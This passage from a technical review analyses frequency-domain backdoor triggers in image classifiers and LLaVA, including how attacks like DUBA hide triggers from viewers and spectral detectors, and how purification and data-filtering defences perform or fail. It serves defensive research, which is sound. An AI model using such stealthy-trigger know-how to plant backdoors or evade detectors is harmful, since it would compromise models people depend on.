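A trigger has a fixed number of cycles per image width, but its cycles per degree of visual angle depend on display size and viewing distance. Suppose a 224×224-pixel photograph fills a 10-centimetre square on a screen and contains a wave of either six or 56 cycles. From half a metre away, these waves have 0.5 and 4.9 cycles per degree, so the 56-cycle wave is near the eye's peak sensitivity. From three metres, they have 3.1 and 29 cycles per degree, and the six-cycle wave is easier to see. Viewing the image as a thumbnail has much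 the same effect as stepping back, so anyone checking a dataset by eye should look at the images both enlarged and as thumbnails.

At an amplitude of 20, either wave would be easy to see on plain grey from half a metre. In a photograph, detail masks patterns of similar frequency and direction, making them harder to see. Fine stripes disappear in foliage but stand out in a clear sky. A wave with one or two cycles can pass for uneven lighting even in the sky, though six regular bands would look odd there.

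### Maximum change, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Few papers test visibility on people. Most report one or more of these measures:

- The **maximum pixel change** is the trigger's amplitude. It ignores how many pixels change.
- **PSNR** averages the squared change over the whole image. It ignores both the location and the frequency of the change.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. Identical images score 1.
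- **LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between their internal features, weighted to fit people's judgements. Identical images score 0.

In each window, SSIM is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\tilde x}+C_1)(2\sigma_{x\tilde x}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\tilde x}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\tilde x}^2+C_2)}$$

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance, σ with both subscripts the covariance between the two images, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants. The table applies these measures to the two waves at an amplitude of 20. The values are calculated for a mid-grey region whose texture is unrelated to the waves, with a standard deviation of 10 levels for moderate texture and 50 for busy texture.

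| | Six cycles | 56 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum pixel change | 20 | 20 |
| PSNR | 25.1 dB | 25.1 dB |
| SSIM, moderate texture | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| SSIM, busy texture | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Cycles per degree from 0.5 m | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Cycles per degree from 3 m | 3.1 | 29 |

The maximum change and PSNR do not distinguish between the fine and slow waves. SSIM penalises the fine wave much more because its standard window is only 11 pixels wide. Within that window, the slow wave mostly shifts the mean brightness, which has little effect on the score. SSIM's ranking matches what a viewer would see at a desk, but not from across the room. A high SSIM is therefore weak evidence that a smooth trigger is invisible.

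LPIPS has no simple relation to frequency, so its value for a given trigger has to be measured. It also has no setting for viewing distance. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured five attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. FIBA, like *FreqDoor*, mixes the low-frequency amplitudes of two images, and DUBA is the paper's own attack.

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
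|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 35.1 dB | 0.979 | 0.008 |
| Blended picture | 20.6 dB | 0.896 | 0.183 |
| *WaNet* | 29.7 dB | 0.951 | 0.093 |
| FIBA | 30.6 dB | 0.969 | 0.076 |
| DUBA | 36.2 dB | 0.976 | 0.007 |

The patch is plainly visible, yet it has the best SSIM and almost the best LPIPS. All three measures average over the image, so a strong change in one corner has little effect on the scores. They are more useful for comparing overlays with each other than with a patch.

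### DUBA and the attempt to hide in both domains

DUBA is designed to hide a trigger from both people and frequency analysis. A wavelet transform first splits the image into a coarse version and layers of detail at successive scales. The attacker leaves the finest layer unchanged and mixes detail from a fixed picture, a dog's ear in the main experiments, into the second and third layers, which cover roughly 14 to 56 cycles across a 224-pixel image. The attacker then replaces the amplitude of every Fourier component with that of the clean image but keeps the altered phase, so a plot of the amplitudes would look clean.

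The next step mixes the altered image with the clean one after two successive cosine transforms. Gao and colleagues note that mixing after one transform would be the same as mixing the pixels directly, and they use two to achieve a "deeper" fusion. Two linear transforms are still linear, however, and their equations reduce to

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda^2x_{\text{altered}}+(1-\lambda^2)\,x$$

which is an ordinary blend of pixels. With their setting of λ = 0.7, the step reduces the trigger to 49% of its strength. A final step masks parts of it at random.

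Their test of different λ values therefore measures the effect of amplitude. Keeping 4% of the change gave an ASR of 52.4%, 9% gave 70.1%, 25% gave 95.4% and 49% gave 99.98%. DUBA is thus faint on CIFAR-10 partly because the change is scaled down. Its PSNR there is 38.0 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 3.2 levels.

Zeng and colleagues' detector, which looks for high-frequency artefacts, flagged 49.96% of DUBA images, compared with 91.72% of images with a *BadNets* patch and 58.2% of FIBA images. Gao and colleagues count the DUBA result as evasion. They give no false-alarm rate for the comparison, but if false alarms are rare, a detector that flags half of the poisoned images would still expose a poisoned dataset.

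### Why a slower wave needs more amplitude

Slow waves resemble the ordinary shading in photographs, and the separability objective behind the checkerboard trigger makes it possible to estimate what this costs an attacker. For a single wave of amplitude *A* and frequency *f*, the separability *R* is proportional to the wave's power divided by the power *P* of photographs at that frequency. With *P* falling as 1/*f*²,

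$$R\propto\frac{A^2}{P(f)}\propto A^2f^2\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad\frac{A_{\text{slow}}}{A_{\text{fast}}}=\frac{f_{\text{fast}}}{f_{\text{slow}}}\ \text{ for equal }R$$

Lowering the frequency of a wave trigger makes it more robust to downsampling but also more visible. To remain equally separable, a wave at a quarter of the frequency needs four times the amplitude, which lowers the PSNR by 12 dB. On a 32-pixel image, a wave of three cycles and amplitude 40 would be as separable as one of 12 cycles and amplitude 10. Averaging 2×2 groups of pixels would leave the slow wave with an amplitude of about 38. The fast wave's amplitude would fall to 3.8, and it would appear at a false frequency of four cycles.

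This scaling is inferred from a simplified model, not measured. The closest test is in *Rethinking CNN’s Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* (Rao, Wang and Liu, 2024), which added fixed random noise to either the low or the high coefficients of the cosine transform, at five strengths in each band. In the high band, a strength of 0.06 was enough for a high ASR. The low band needed 0.8, about 13 times as much, and its ASR was still lower. These strengths apply to coefficients, not pixels. If the low band was the lowest third of the coefficients in each direction, as elsewhere in the paper, the model predicts a factor of about seven on 32-pixel images, which is in the right direction but underestimates the gap.

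Rao and colleagues attribute the gap to the link between low frequencies and labels. The broad shapes in a photograph largely determine its class, so a low-frequency trigger competes with strong evidence for the true label. The network can learn a high-frequency trigger with less interference.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) supports the same idea with a mathematical analysis of simple classifiers and an experiment on CIFAR-10. It finds that attacks are most effective when the trigger lies along directions in which the data vary little. An earlier experiment fits less well. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), Truong, Jones and colleagues built a trigger from low-variance components of the training data and compared it with a sinusoid that repeats every 40 pixels, or 5.6 times across a 224-pixel image. They blended the low-variance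 pattern at 50% opacity and the sinusoid at 10%, the highest opacity each could have before the change became obvious. The table shows the ASR with 10% of the target class replaced by poisoned images.

| Network and dataset | Sinusoid | Low-variance pattern | Black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 55% | 74% |
| NasNet, CIFAR-10 | 63% | 6% | 74% |
| NasNet-Mobile, CIFAR-10 | 79% | 16% | 67% |
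| ResNet-50, Flowers | 24% | 26% | 75% |
| NasNet, Flowers | 18% | 6% | 65% |
| NasNet-Mobile, Flowers | 14% | 12% | 33% |

The sinusoid beat the low-variance pattern in five of the six cases. Blending at 10% also dims the whole picture by a tenth, which the networks may have learned as part of the trigger. The sinusoid did far worse on Flowers, a set of 224-pixel photographs of five kinds of flower, than on CIFAR-10. Flowers had fewer than 100 poisoned images per attack and CIFAR-10 about 300, so either the content of the photographs or the number of examples could explain the difference.

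The optimised smooth trigger, which a network learned within one pass through the data, is the clearest counterexample to this scaling. The model treats a network as one weighted sum of pixels and photographs as random noise with a fixed spectrum. It omits what a network has already learned to respond to, such as the weakness that Zeng and colleagues exploited. The scaling is therefore a better guide to plain waves than to optimised patterns.

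An experiment that varied frequency and amplitude independently would measure the trade-off directly, but recent work has only partly done this. The band test by Prodhan and colleagues varied both together, since the low-band trigger changed a typical pixel by nearly nine levels and the high-band trigger by about one. The SSIM was 0.957 for the low band and 0.997 for the high band.

### Giving up robustness for invisibility

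An attacker can also make a visible trigger faint by discarding its low frequencies. Rao and colleagues took images with a *BadNets* patch and kept only the part of the patch's change that lay in the upper half of the frequency range both horizontally and vertically. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 99.99% to 99.82%. On a vision transformer, it rose from 93.77% to 99.12%.

The part they kept has more than eight cycles in each direction across a 32-pixel image, so halving the image would weaken it and shift what remains to false frequencies. A small square patch, by contrast, has most of its energy below eight cycles. A high ASR on unprocessed images does not reflect this loss.

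The researchers' own attack uses fine detail as its trigger, although they describe it as based on "low-frequency semantic information". It takes low-frequency coefficients from an image of the target class and adds them to the high-frequency coefficients of another image. On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was at least 99.9% at a strength of 0.2 or more, and the change became noticeable to people at 0.5.

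### Amplitude in training and in use

Barni and colleagues' ramp worked better when the attacker kept it faint during training and made it stronger at test time. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested the same strategy on CIFAR-10, using correctly labelled poisoned images and a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in the corner. They first altered each poisoned image with an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to mislead a classifier, so that the network could not easily rely on the original content.

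With 75 poisoned images, or 1.5% of the target class, the attack failed when the trigger's amplitude was reduced from 255 to 64 or less. With 300 images, it worked even at an amplitude of 16. Between 16 and 64, the effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the amplitude, and going from 64 to 255 added little. In a later test with copies of the pattern in all four corners, the model was trained with the pattern at an amplitude of 16 and tested with it at full strength. Wherever the faint pattern had an attack success rate above 20%, the full-strength pattern raised it to nearly 100%.

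The training images also contain an adversarial perturbation, which can change them much more than the faint trigger pattern does. Measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, a single corner pattern of amplitude 16 changed an image by at most about 83, while the perturbation could reach 300. A person is more likely to notice the perturbation than the trigger.

Amplifying the trigger at test time does not always help much. In DUBA's experiments, when the model was trained at a mixing strength of 0.2, raising the strength to 0.6 at test time increased the attack success rate only from 85.6% to 87.9%. Training at 0.4 and attacking at 0.6 gave 99.98%. The trigger appears to need some minimum strength in training.

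Training with a very strong trigger can also be counterproductive. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* reports a CIFAR-10 experiment in which a ResNet-18 learned a 2×2-pixel corner trigger. As the training trigger got stronger, the attack success rate peaked and then fell, while clean accuracy kept rising. The analysis assumes a limit on the trigger's strength at test time. A network trained on a very strong trigger can probably classify it correctly while giving it little weight, so it responds poorly to a weaker version.

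*A4O* (2025) tests an existing backdoor by dividing the trigger's magnitude by successively larger whole numbers, and finds that the attack success rate falls consistently. A defence that weakens inputs should therefore work best when the attacker trained with a strong trigger and cannot strengthen it when attacking.

### Poisoning rate, size and colour

More poisoned images can compensate for a weak signal, but the images must also isolate the trigger as the cause of the label. Truong and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with the same number of sinusoidal images drawn either from one class or from all the others. On ResNet-50, the ASR was 58% with one source class and 97% with many. If every poisoned image shows a truck, the network can learn a rule that requires both a truck and the trigger, whereas images from many classes have only the trigger in common. The sinusoid also needed fewer poisoned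 images than their other patterns, and on NasNet it was already very effective with 2% of the target class.

Abad and colleagues (2023) studied patches systematically and in more detail, training 11,120 backdoored models. The patches were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width, in five positions and up to three colours, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%. Patch size affected the ASR more than the poisoning rate did. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, enlarging a black patch from 6% to 8% of the width raised ResNet's ASR from 40% to more than 90%.

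The training method helps explain the large effect. Abad and colleagues started from networks trained on ImageNet and froze most of the layers, so the networks could not develop new filters for the trigger. A larger patch has more energy, and more of that energy lies at low frequencies, so the patch is more likely to affect existing features. When they froze all of AlexNet's layers except the last, the ASR was close to zero.

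No patch colour or position worked best everywhere. A black patch in the corner of a handwritten digit image failed because the background was already black. Small black and white patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images were ineffective on three of the four networks. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the middle was the only reliably effective position. In each case, the contrast between the patch and what usually appears in that position seems to matter more than the patch itself.

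Faint triggers that cover the whole image needed more poisoned data than patches did. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the highest ASR was 99% for patches, 90% for SSBA (which uses a neural network to hide a faint, image-specific pattern) and 59% for *WaNet*. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and *WaNet* 12%. *WaNet*'s designers assumed that the attacker controls the training of the entire network, so its weak result with mostly frozen layers is unsurprising. Abad and colleagues did not vary opacity, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from faintness and how much from the shape of the change.

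### What augmentation teaches a model

Most training pipelines alter each image at random on every pass, for example by flipping, cropping or resizing it. This augmentation also alters the trigger. If the label stays the same and enough of the trigger remains, the network learns to respond to the altered copies too.

ImageNet training commonly crops each image to between 8% and 100% of its area and resizes the crop to a fixed size. A square crop then covers between 28% and 100% of the width, so the network receives between 1.7 and six cycles of a six-cycle wave. A model trained this way should tolerate later changes of scale better than one that always received all six. It should also be worse at distinguishing a six-cycle trigger from a three-cycle one, which was also hard for the traffic-sign network of Barni and colleagues.

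Augmentation can also prevent a backdoor from forming. Tsipras and colleagues used random flips and crops that shift the image by up to two pixels. Their corner trigger became almost useless because it often moved to the other side or fell partly outside the crop. They then placed a suitably mirrored copy in each corner, so that flipping left the overall pattern unchanged and some of it always stayed visible. With this trigger, the attack success rate was higher with augmentation than without it. They suggest that augmented images are harder to classify, which encourages the network to rely on the trigger.

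*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that flipping the input at test time works well against a 3×3 square in one corner, whether the attacker pastes or blends it, but fails against the symmetrical four-corner trigger. Flipping moves the single square away from the position where the network learned it. ShrinkPad, a defence that shrinks the image by a few pixels and pads it at a random position, exploits the same dependence on position.

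An attacker can anticipate such changes by applying random transformations to the poisoned images before training. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) compares standard attacks with versions that use this method, under flipping and two settings of ShrinkPad. The method matters for physical triggers because a sticker's position, size and brightness vary from photo to photo. Moderate resizing changes the scale of a smooth overlay but preserves most of its amplitude, so the network can still learn the trigger from the transformed copies. Many resized copies of an image with a one-pixel checkerboard would contain almost no trigger, leaving the network little to associate with the target label.

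Attackers who control training can also make the backdoor respond to fewer variations of the trigger. *WaNet* and the low-pass attack both did this by training the network on near-copies of the trigger with correct labels. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses the term "robust inputs" for inputs on which a slightly altered trigger still activates the backdoor. Having more robust inputs helps the attacker in uncontrolled conditions, but it also makes accidental activation more likely and gives an auditor more patterns that would reveal the backdoor.

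An overlay trigger that fails after a two-pixel shift in a model trained without augmentation may survive the same shift in a model trained with augmentation. A test of a defence therefore needs to specify both the trigger and how the model was trained.

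## Filtering the input to remove a trigger

A defender who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can still alter every picture before the model receives it, to break any trigger while keeping the scene recognisable. This is called purification. A low attack success rate (ASR) alone doesn't show that purification worked, because a filter that made every picture unrecognisable would also stop most triggers. Researchers therefore also report **poisoned accuracy**, the share of triggered images that receive their correct label after filtering.

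### What each filter removes

Shrinking an image and enlarging it again removes detail too fine for the small version, and blurring also mainly removes fine detail. JPEG compression rounds the cosine coefficients of each 8×8 block, usually with larger steps for finer detail. In an image 32 pixels wide, JPEG at quality 50 with the standard brightness table rounds the coefficient nearest to a horizontal wave of six cycles across the image to a multiple of 16, and the one nearest to a wave of 14 cycles to a multiple of 61.

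Added noise works differently, because random noise has the same power at every frequency. A pattern that covers the whole image is hard to hide this way. Suppose a 32×32 greyscale image contains a sinusoid of amplitude 20, and a defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels. A detector that knows the pattern would still find it about 45 standard deviations above the noise. The harm to fine triggers comes from the denoising that follows. At frequencies where photographs are normally weaker than the noise, a denoiser cannot distinguish detail from noise and suppresses both. The best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, multiplies each component by

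$$H(f)=\frac{P(f)}{P(f)+N}$$

where *P* is the average power of photographs at frequency *f* and *N* is the power of the noise. Since *P* falls as 1/*f*², the filter leaves slow waves almost untouched.

The table shows how much of a horizontal wave's amplitude remains at its original frequency after four treatments of a 32-pixel image. The values are calculated, and the last two columns assume photographs with a standard deviation of 50 levels.

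| Cycles | Halved and enlarged, bilinear | Gaussian blur, 3×3 | Noise of 10 levels, denoised | Noise of 52 levels, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | over 99% | 98% |
| 3 | 84% | 92% | 99% | 84% |
| 6 | 48% | 69% | 97% | 56% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% | 93% | 31% |
| 14 | 0% | 4% | 86% | 19% |

Enlarging the image causes much of the loss in the first column. The half-size image still contains 83% of the six-cycle wave, but the smoothing from bilinear enlargement reduces this to 48%.

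Diffusion-based restoration uses an image generator trained to remove noise in many small steps. The defender damages the picture with noise or blur, and the generator fills in plausible detail based on what survived, so a smooth trigger can pass through as if it were part of the scene. *ZIP* blurs the image before restoring it. *SampDetox* adds light noise to the whole image and denoises it, then uses structural similarity (SSIM) to locate visible triggers and applies heavier noise there. Its recommended settings are 20 and 120 diffusion steps, which correspond to the 10 and 52 levels in the table under the original linear noise schedule. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same settings. SSIM is barely affected by gradual changes in brightness across an image, so the heavier noise may never reach a smooth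 trigger.

Filters spare low frequencies because deleting them would remove much of the scene as well.

### *Lite-BD* step by step

Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, first compared ten pairs of damaging and repairing steps on 100 CIFAR-10 images and five attacks. Shrinking to half size and enlarging again reduced the ASR most on average, followed by blurring and sharpening. Only one of the five attacks used a smooth trigger, so the average says little about how the winner handles such triggers. Their defence adds a second stage for triggers that survive resizing:

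1. Record the label that the model gives to the original image.
2. Shrink the image by a randomly chosen factor with bilinear resizing.
3. Enlarge it with a pretrained super-resolution network, which adds plausible fine detail.
4. Query the model again. If the label has changed, treat the change as evidence of a trigger and return the enlarged image.
5. Otherwise, take the Fourier transform and divide the spectrum into concentric rings, from slow waves at the centre to fine ones at the edge.
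6. Delete one ring at a time and query the model on each filtered image.
7. If any deletion changes the label, keep the version that lost the highest frequencies, sharpen its edges and return it.
8. If nothing changes the label, assume that the image is clean and return the original.

The last rule means that a trigger that survives every test reaches the model at full strength.

Miah and Bi tested each stage separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per attack, using the super-resolution network Real-ESRGAN. They call Barni and colleagues' sinusoid attack SIG and Zeng and colleagues' optimised smooth trigger LF. Each cell gives the ASR first and poisoned accuracy second.

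| Trigger | Resizing alone | Ring removal alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoid (SIG) | 95.3% / 4.4% | 3.2% / 63.2% | 22.6% / 48.4% |
| Smooth trigger (LF) | 94.4% / 7.5% | 21.1% / 68.9% | 11.1% / 74.8% |
| *BadNets* patch | 4.0% / 91.9% | 98.2% / 4.0% | 1.7% / 92.1% |
| Blended picture | 3.8% / 84.1% | 84.2% / 14.2% | 1.4% / 84.5% |
| *WaNet* | 6.6% / 87.8% | 98.2% / 3.9% | 4.3% / 89.3% |

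Resizing had almost no effect on the two smooth triggers and nearly eliminated the other three. The result for *WaNet* is consistent with its spectrum, since its warp mostly changes fine detail. The patch result is harder to explain by frequency, because the patch was 6×6 pixels and a uniform square of that size would have most of its energy at low frequencies. The super-resolution network may have redrawn the patch, or the model may have depended on the patch's exact edges.

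Ring removal reversed the pattern. A sinusoid occupies one frequency, so deleting the right ring removes it completely, whereas a patch spreads over many rings and loses only a little with each deletion. LFBA's three-wave trigger could evade this defence if its waves were in different rings, because deleting any one ring would leave the others. Miah and Bi did not test such a trigger.

### Why the sinusoid survives resizing

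In Miah and Bi's experiments, resizing defeated the triggers that depend on fine detail but not the sinusoid. This is evidence against their explanation that the sinusoid survived because of "high-frequency components distributed across the spatial dimensions", since resizing should have defeated a high-frequency wave too.

Miah and Bi do not state how many cycles their sinusoid had. The original attack on 32-pixel traffic signs used six, as did Zhao and Lao's reproduction of it in *UltraClean* (2023). Six cycles are below the Nyquist limit of a half-size image, and remain so until the image is 12 pixels wide. If Miah and Bi kept the published setting, the wave survived because its frequency was low. They describe the other surviving trigger as having smooth transitions over the whole image, and that description would then apply to both.

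They also argue that super-resolution networks will not recreate triggers, because triggers don't look like the images the networks were trained on. This is reasonable for a pattern that shrinking has destroyed, but a six-cycle wave is still in the small image, so the network only has to enlarge it.

Resizing first made the sinusoid harder to remove. Its ASR was 3.2% with ring removal alone and 22.6% with both stages. The super-resolution network may have given the wave sharper edges, which would add harmonics in other rings, but the paper does not examine this.

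### A low ASR without the right answer

The attack success rate (ASR) overstates how well *Lite-BD* works because the defence searches for a version of the image that the model labels differently. Once it finds one, the attack counts as successful only if the final sharpening restores the target label. Poisoned accuracy is the better measure because the new label can still be wrong.

With SwinIR as the super-resolution network, *Lite-BD* reduced the sinusoid's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 1.1%, but poisoned accuracy was only 51.6%. Nearly half of the triggered images were still misclassified, but no longer as the attacker's class. With Real-ESRGAN, the ASR was 35.6% and poisoned accuracy was 42.8%. On MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, the ASR fell to 0.4%, but poisoned accuracy was 26.2%.

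Part of the loss is unavoidable when the trigger shares frequencies with the scene. If a defender divides the spectrum of a 32-pixel image into ten rings, a six-cycle wave falls in the third ring, which spans about 4.5 to 6.8 cycles. That ring also contains about 11% of an average photograph's power, excluding mean brightness. The innermost ring contains about 40% of that power, plus the mean brightness. On a larger image, a ring of the same relative width would cover more cycles, so the defender would need more rings, and more queries, to isolate one wave.

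The label-change rule also lowers accuracy on clean images. If the model's first label is correct, any change makes it wrong, and the defence has several chances to change it. Averaged over ten attacks, *Lite-BD* with Real-ESRGAN reduced clean accuracy from 93.3% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10, from 93.3% to 82.6% on traffic signs and from 93.7% to 73.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

Even these figures may be optimistic. Deleting the innermost ring should change the label of many clean images, and the rule would then return the damaged version. Yet the reported clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.6% to 88.8% for the model with the sinusoidal backdoor. That could happen only if the filter corrected more mistakes than it caused, or if the two measurements used different images or settings.

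The smooth trigger's poisoned accuracy also differs between the main comparison (89.3%) and the stage-by-stage test (74.8%), a gap far too large to come from sampling 1,000 images. The contrast between the stages is large enough to hold despite this discrepancy, but the exact recovery rate is uncertain.

### *ShrinkPad*, *ZIP* and *SampDetox* on the same triggers

Miah and Bi ran three earlier defences on the same backdoored models. The table lists ASR, poisoned accuracy and clean accuracy, in that order.

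| Defence | Sinusoid, CIFAR-10 | Smooth trigger, CIFAR-10 | Sinusoid, traffic signs | Smooth trigger, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ShrinkPad* | 0.1% / 36.1% / 74.2% | 96.8% / 12.2% / 67.5% | 0% / 3.8% / 8.6% | 6.6% / 5.1% / 6.9% |
| *ZIP* | 92.0% / 7.9% / 87.8% | 74.8% / 25.4% / 88.0% | 69.7% / 41.3% / 83.2% | 87.6% / 23.9% / 92.9% |
| *SampDetox* | 30.7% / 30.9% / 77.9% | 40.0% / 51.1% / 78.1% | 62.2% / 45.1% / 78.2% | 51.0% / 52.7% / 87.8% |
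| *Lite-BD*, SwinIR | 1.1% / 51.6% / 86.7% | 1.6% / 89.3% / 87.0% | 4.0% / 62.6% / 84.7% | 0% / 77.5% / 88.0% |

*ZIP* did little against the sinusoidal trigger. On traffic signs, the attack success rate was 69.7% with *ZIP* and 68.0% without any defence. *SampDetox* did better on CIFAR-10 but lost more clean accuracy. Both used diffusion models trained on the datasets under test, an advantage that *Lite-BD* did not have.

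*ShrinkPad* stopped the sinusoid on CIFAR-10 but not Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger. Shrinking shortens the sinusoid's wave and random padding shifts it, so its stripes no longer line up with the ones the model learned. The smooth trigger is probably broad enough to survive both changes. On traffic signs, *ShrinkPad* reduced clean accuracy below 10%, so the low attack success rate there isn't evidence that the defense worked.

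*ShrinkPad*'s results depend heavily on how the model was trained. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested it against an ordinary patch and against PhysicalBA, a patch attack whose training images include physical transformations. On CIFAR-10, *ShrinkPad* reduced the ordinary patch's ASR to 2.85% but also reduced clean accuracy to 57.99%. Against PhysicalBA, clean accuracy stayed at 91.45%, but most of the backdoor survived, with an ASR of 91.14%. Training on transformed images had made the model tolerant of *ShrinkPad* on both clean and triggered images.

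*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes overlays, including the sinusoid and the smooth trigger, by treating the photograph as the noise. It trains a network to recover the trigger from the mixture, then subtracts the trigger from the image. In principle, this can remove a low-frequency trigger without removing the scene's own low-frequency content. It requires a small set of clean images similar to those the model will receive, and a network that can distinguish an unfamiliar overlay from ordinary shading. Across 11 attacks, the paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) 33.25% lower on average than that of competing defences.

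### Does a trigger that survives corruption give itself away?

Some detectors make use of a trigger's robustness. They disturb an input several times and check whether the prediction is suspiciously stable. *STRIP*, which superimposes other pictures on the input, measures stability by the average entropy of the model's outputs:

$$E=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{c}p_{k,c}\log p_{k,c}$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to class *c* for blend *k*. A clean picture usually becomes ambiguous when blended, so its entropy is high. If a trigger still forces the same answer, the entropy is low.

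*SCALE-UP* multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors, clips them at white and measures how often the label stays the same. *TeCo* applies corruptions such as blur, noise and fog at increasing severity and records when each type first changes the label. A clean image's label tends to change at similar severities across types, while a triggered image's label may withstand some corruptions and change early under others.

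Qiao and colleagues' low-frequency trigger kept working under a 5×5 blur that sharply reduced clean accuracy, so a prediction that stays the same under that blur is some evidence of a backdoor. The evidence is weak because roughly half of the clean images would also keep their labels. Testing several corruptions could reduce the false alarms.

A smooth trigger should withstand blur and mild noise better than it withstands fog, because fog adds slow variation of its own. *TeCo* might detect that difference. *SCALE-UP* should work better on a black-and-white patch, which keeps its colours when the pixels are multiplied, than on a faint overlay, which disappears wherever the picture clips to white. These expectations are based on how the methods work, not on measured results.

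*STRIP* has had mixed results on smooth triggers. Zhao and Lao found that it could not separate training images containing a six-cycle sinusoid from clean ones, because the entropies of the two groups largely overlapped. Blending two pictures equally would reduce the sinusoid's amplitude from 20 to 10, and Barni and colleagues found that even an amplitude of 20 was often too weak at test time. But in the *FreqDoor* experiments, *STRIP* detected at least half of the triggered images on two of three models. *STRIP* probably works only when the trigger is strong enough to survive the blending.

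If heavy corruption leaves an image's label unchanged, a stability detector treats the image as suspicious, while *Lite-BD* eventually classifies it as clean. A defender who combines the two has to decide which disturbances should change a clean image's label.

### Filtering the training images

A team that trains its own model can look for poisoned images before the backdoor forms. *UltraClean* first trains a temporary model on the suspect data. It then makes two denoised copies of each image, one with a median filter and one with non-local means, which averages similar-looking regions. If *v* is the model's list of class probabilities for the original, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are those for the copies, the image's score is

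$$s=\lVert v-v_1\rVert_1+\lVert v-v_2\rVert_1$$

The method removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. It assumes that denoising disturbs a trigger more than a clean image, which is doubtful for a smooth trigger.

Zhao and Lao tested this on 4,772 traffic signs, 148 of which contained the six-cycle sinusoid at an amplitude of 20. They measured the attack success rate at an amplitude of 80.

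| Images removed | Poisoned images caught | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.49% | 51.53% |
| 10% | 9.45% | 96.52% | 40.08% |
| 20% | 25.00% | 93.40% | 10.69% |
| 30% | 39.86% | 88.54% | 1.91% |

The first cut was no better than chance, since removing 10% of the images at random would catch about 10% of the poisoned ones. The later cuts were only slightly better than chance. For comparison, removing 10% of CIFAR-10 caught 88.80% of the images poisoned by the label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry.

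Still, ASR fell sharply even though about 89 of the 148 poisoned images remained. *UltraClean* may have removed the most influential ones, as Zhao and Lao suggest in a related test, or the attack may have had close to the minimum number of poisoned images it needed. Training a model after removing the same number of images at random would help separate these explanations.

The scores were more useful when the defender knew which class was poisoned. In the ten classes where the attack worked best, *UltraClean* detected between 46.62% and 91.66% of the poisoned images. The attack success rate after retraining ranged from 0% to 61.92%.

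Training on denoised images is not a substitute for removing the poisoned ones. For a *BadNets* patch, the ASR was still about 90% with either filter, because the network learned what remained of the patch. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a more selective method, which perturbs one frequency band in unlabelled training images, and reports that the ASR fell from 99.78% to 0%. Such a method can disrupt a smooth trigger only if its band reaches down to the trigger's frequency.

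### Larger images and vision-language models

Results on 32-pixel images do not always carry over to larger ones. When Yu and colleagues blended a random pattern into images at 20% opacity and applied *SampDetox*, the ASR fell to 0.72% on CIFAR-10 but was still 97.71% on Imagenette, a ten-class photo dataset used at 256×256 pixels. One likely reason is that the larger images give the model 64 times as many pixels over which to average out the same noise. *ZIP*, which blurs the image, reduced the ASR to 4.58% on Imagenette.

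Yu and colleagues did not test a sinusoid or an optimised smooth trigger. The closest trigger they tested was a cartoon blended at 10% opacity, which contains broad shapes as well as outlines. With *ZIP*, its attack success rate on Imagenette was 15.77%, the highest of the five triggers.

Their own defence, *SemPurify*, blurs the picture and restores it with a text-to-image model, guided by descriptive tags and by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the original image. Against the cartoon, tags alone gave an ASR of 0.31% and a poisoned accuracy of 60.22%. The embedding alone gave 6.96% and 72.58%, so it preserved more of the scene and apparently more of the trigger. Using both gave 6.11% and 77.65%. The method took about half a second per image on an A100 graphics processor, compared with one second for *ZIP* and 12 for *SampDetox*.

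Filtering has been less successful on models that answer in text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and trained only the projector, as in the *FreqDoor* experiments. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for questions about images (VQAv2) and then for captions (COCO).

| Filter | *BadNets* patch | Blended cartoon | *WaNet* |
|---|---|---|---|
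| None | 100% / 99.2% | 100% / 99.6% | 100% / 98.8% |
| Partial blur | 100% / 84.8% | 100% / 97.3% | 99.2% / 99.2% |
| Flip, shrink and rotate | 82.8% / 31.3% | 97.7% / 87.5% | 92.6% / 59.4% |
| *SampDetox* | 94.5% / 40.6% | 98.8% / 90.2% | 95.3% / 87.5% |
| *ZIP* | 80.5% / 34.3% | 84.8% / 65.2% | 7.0% / 5.9% |

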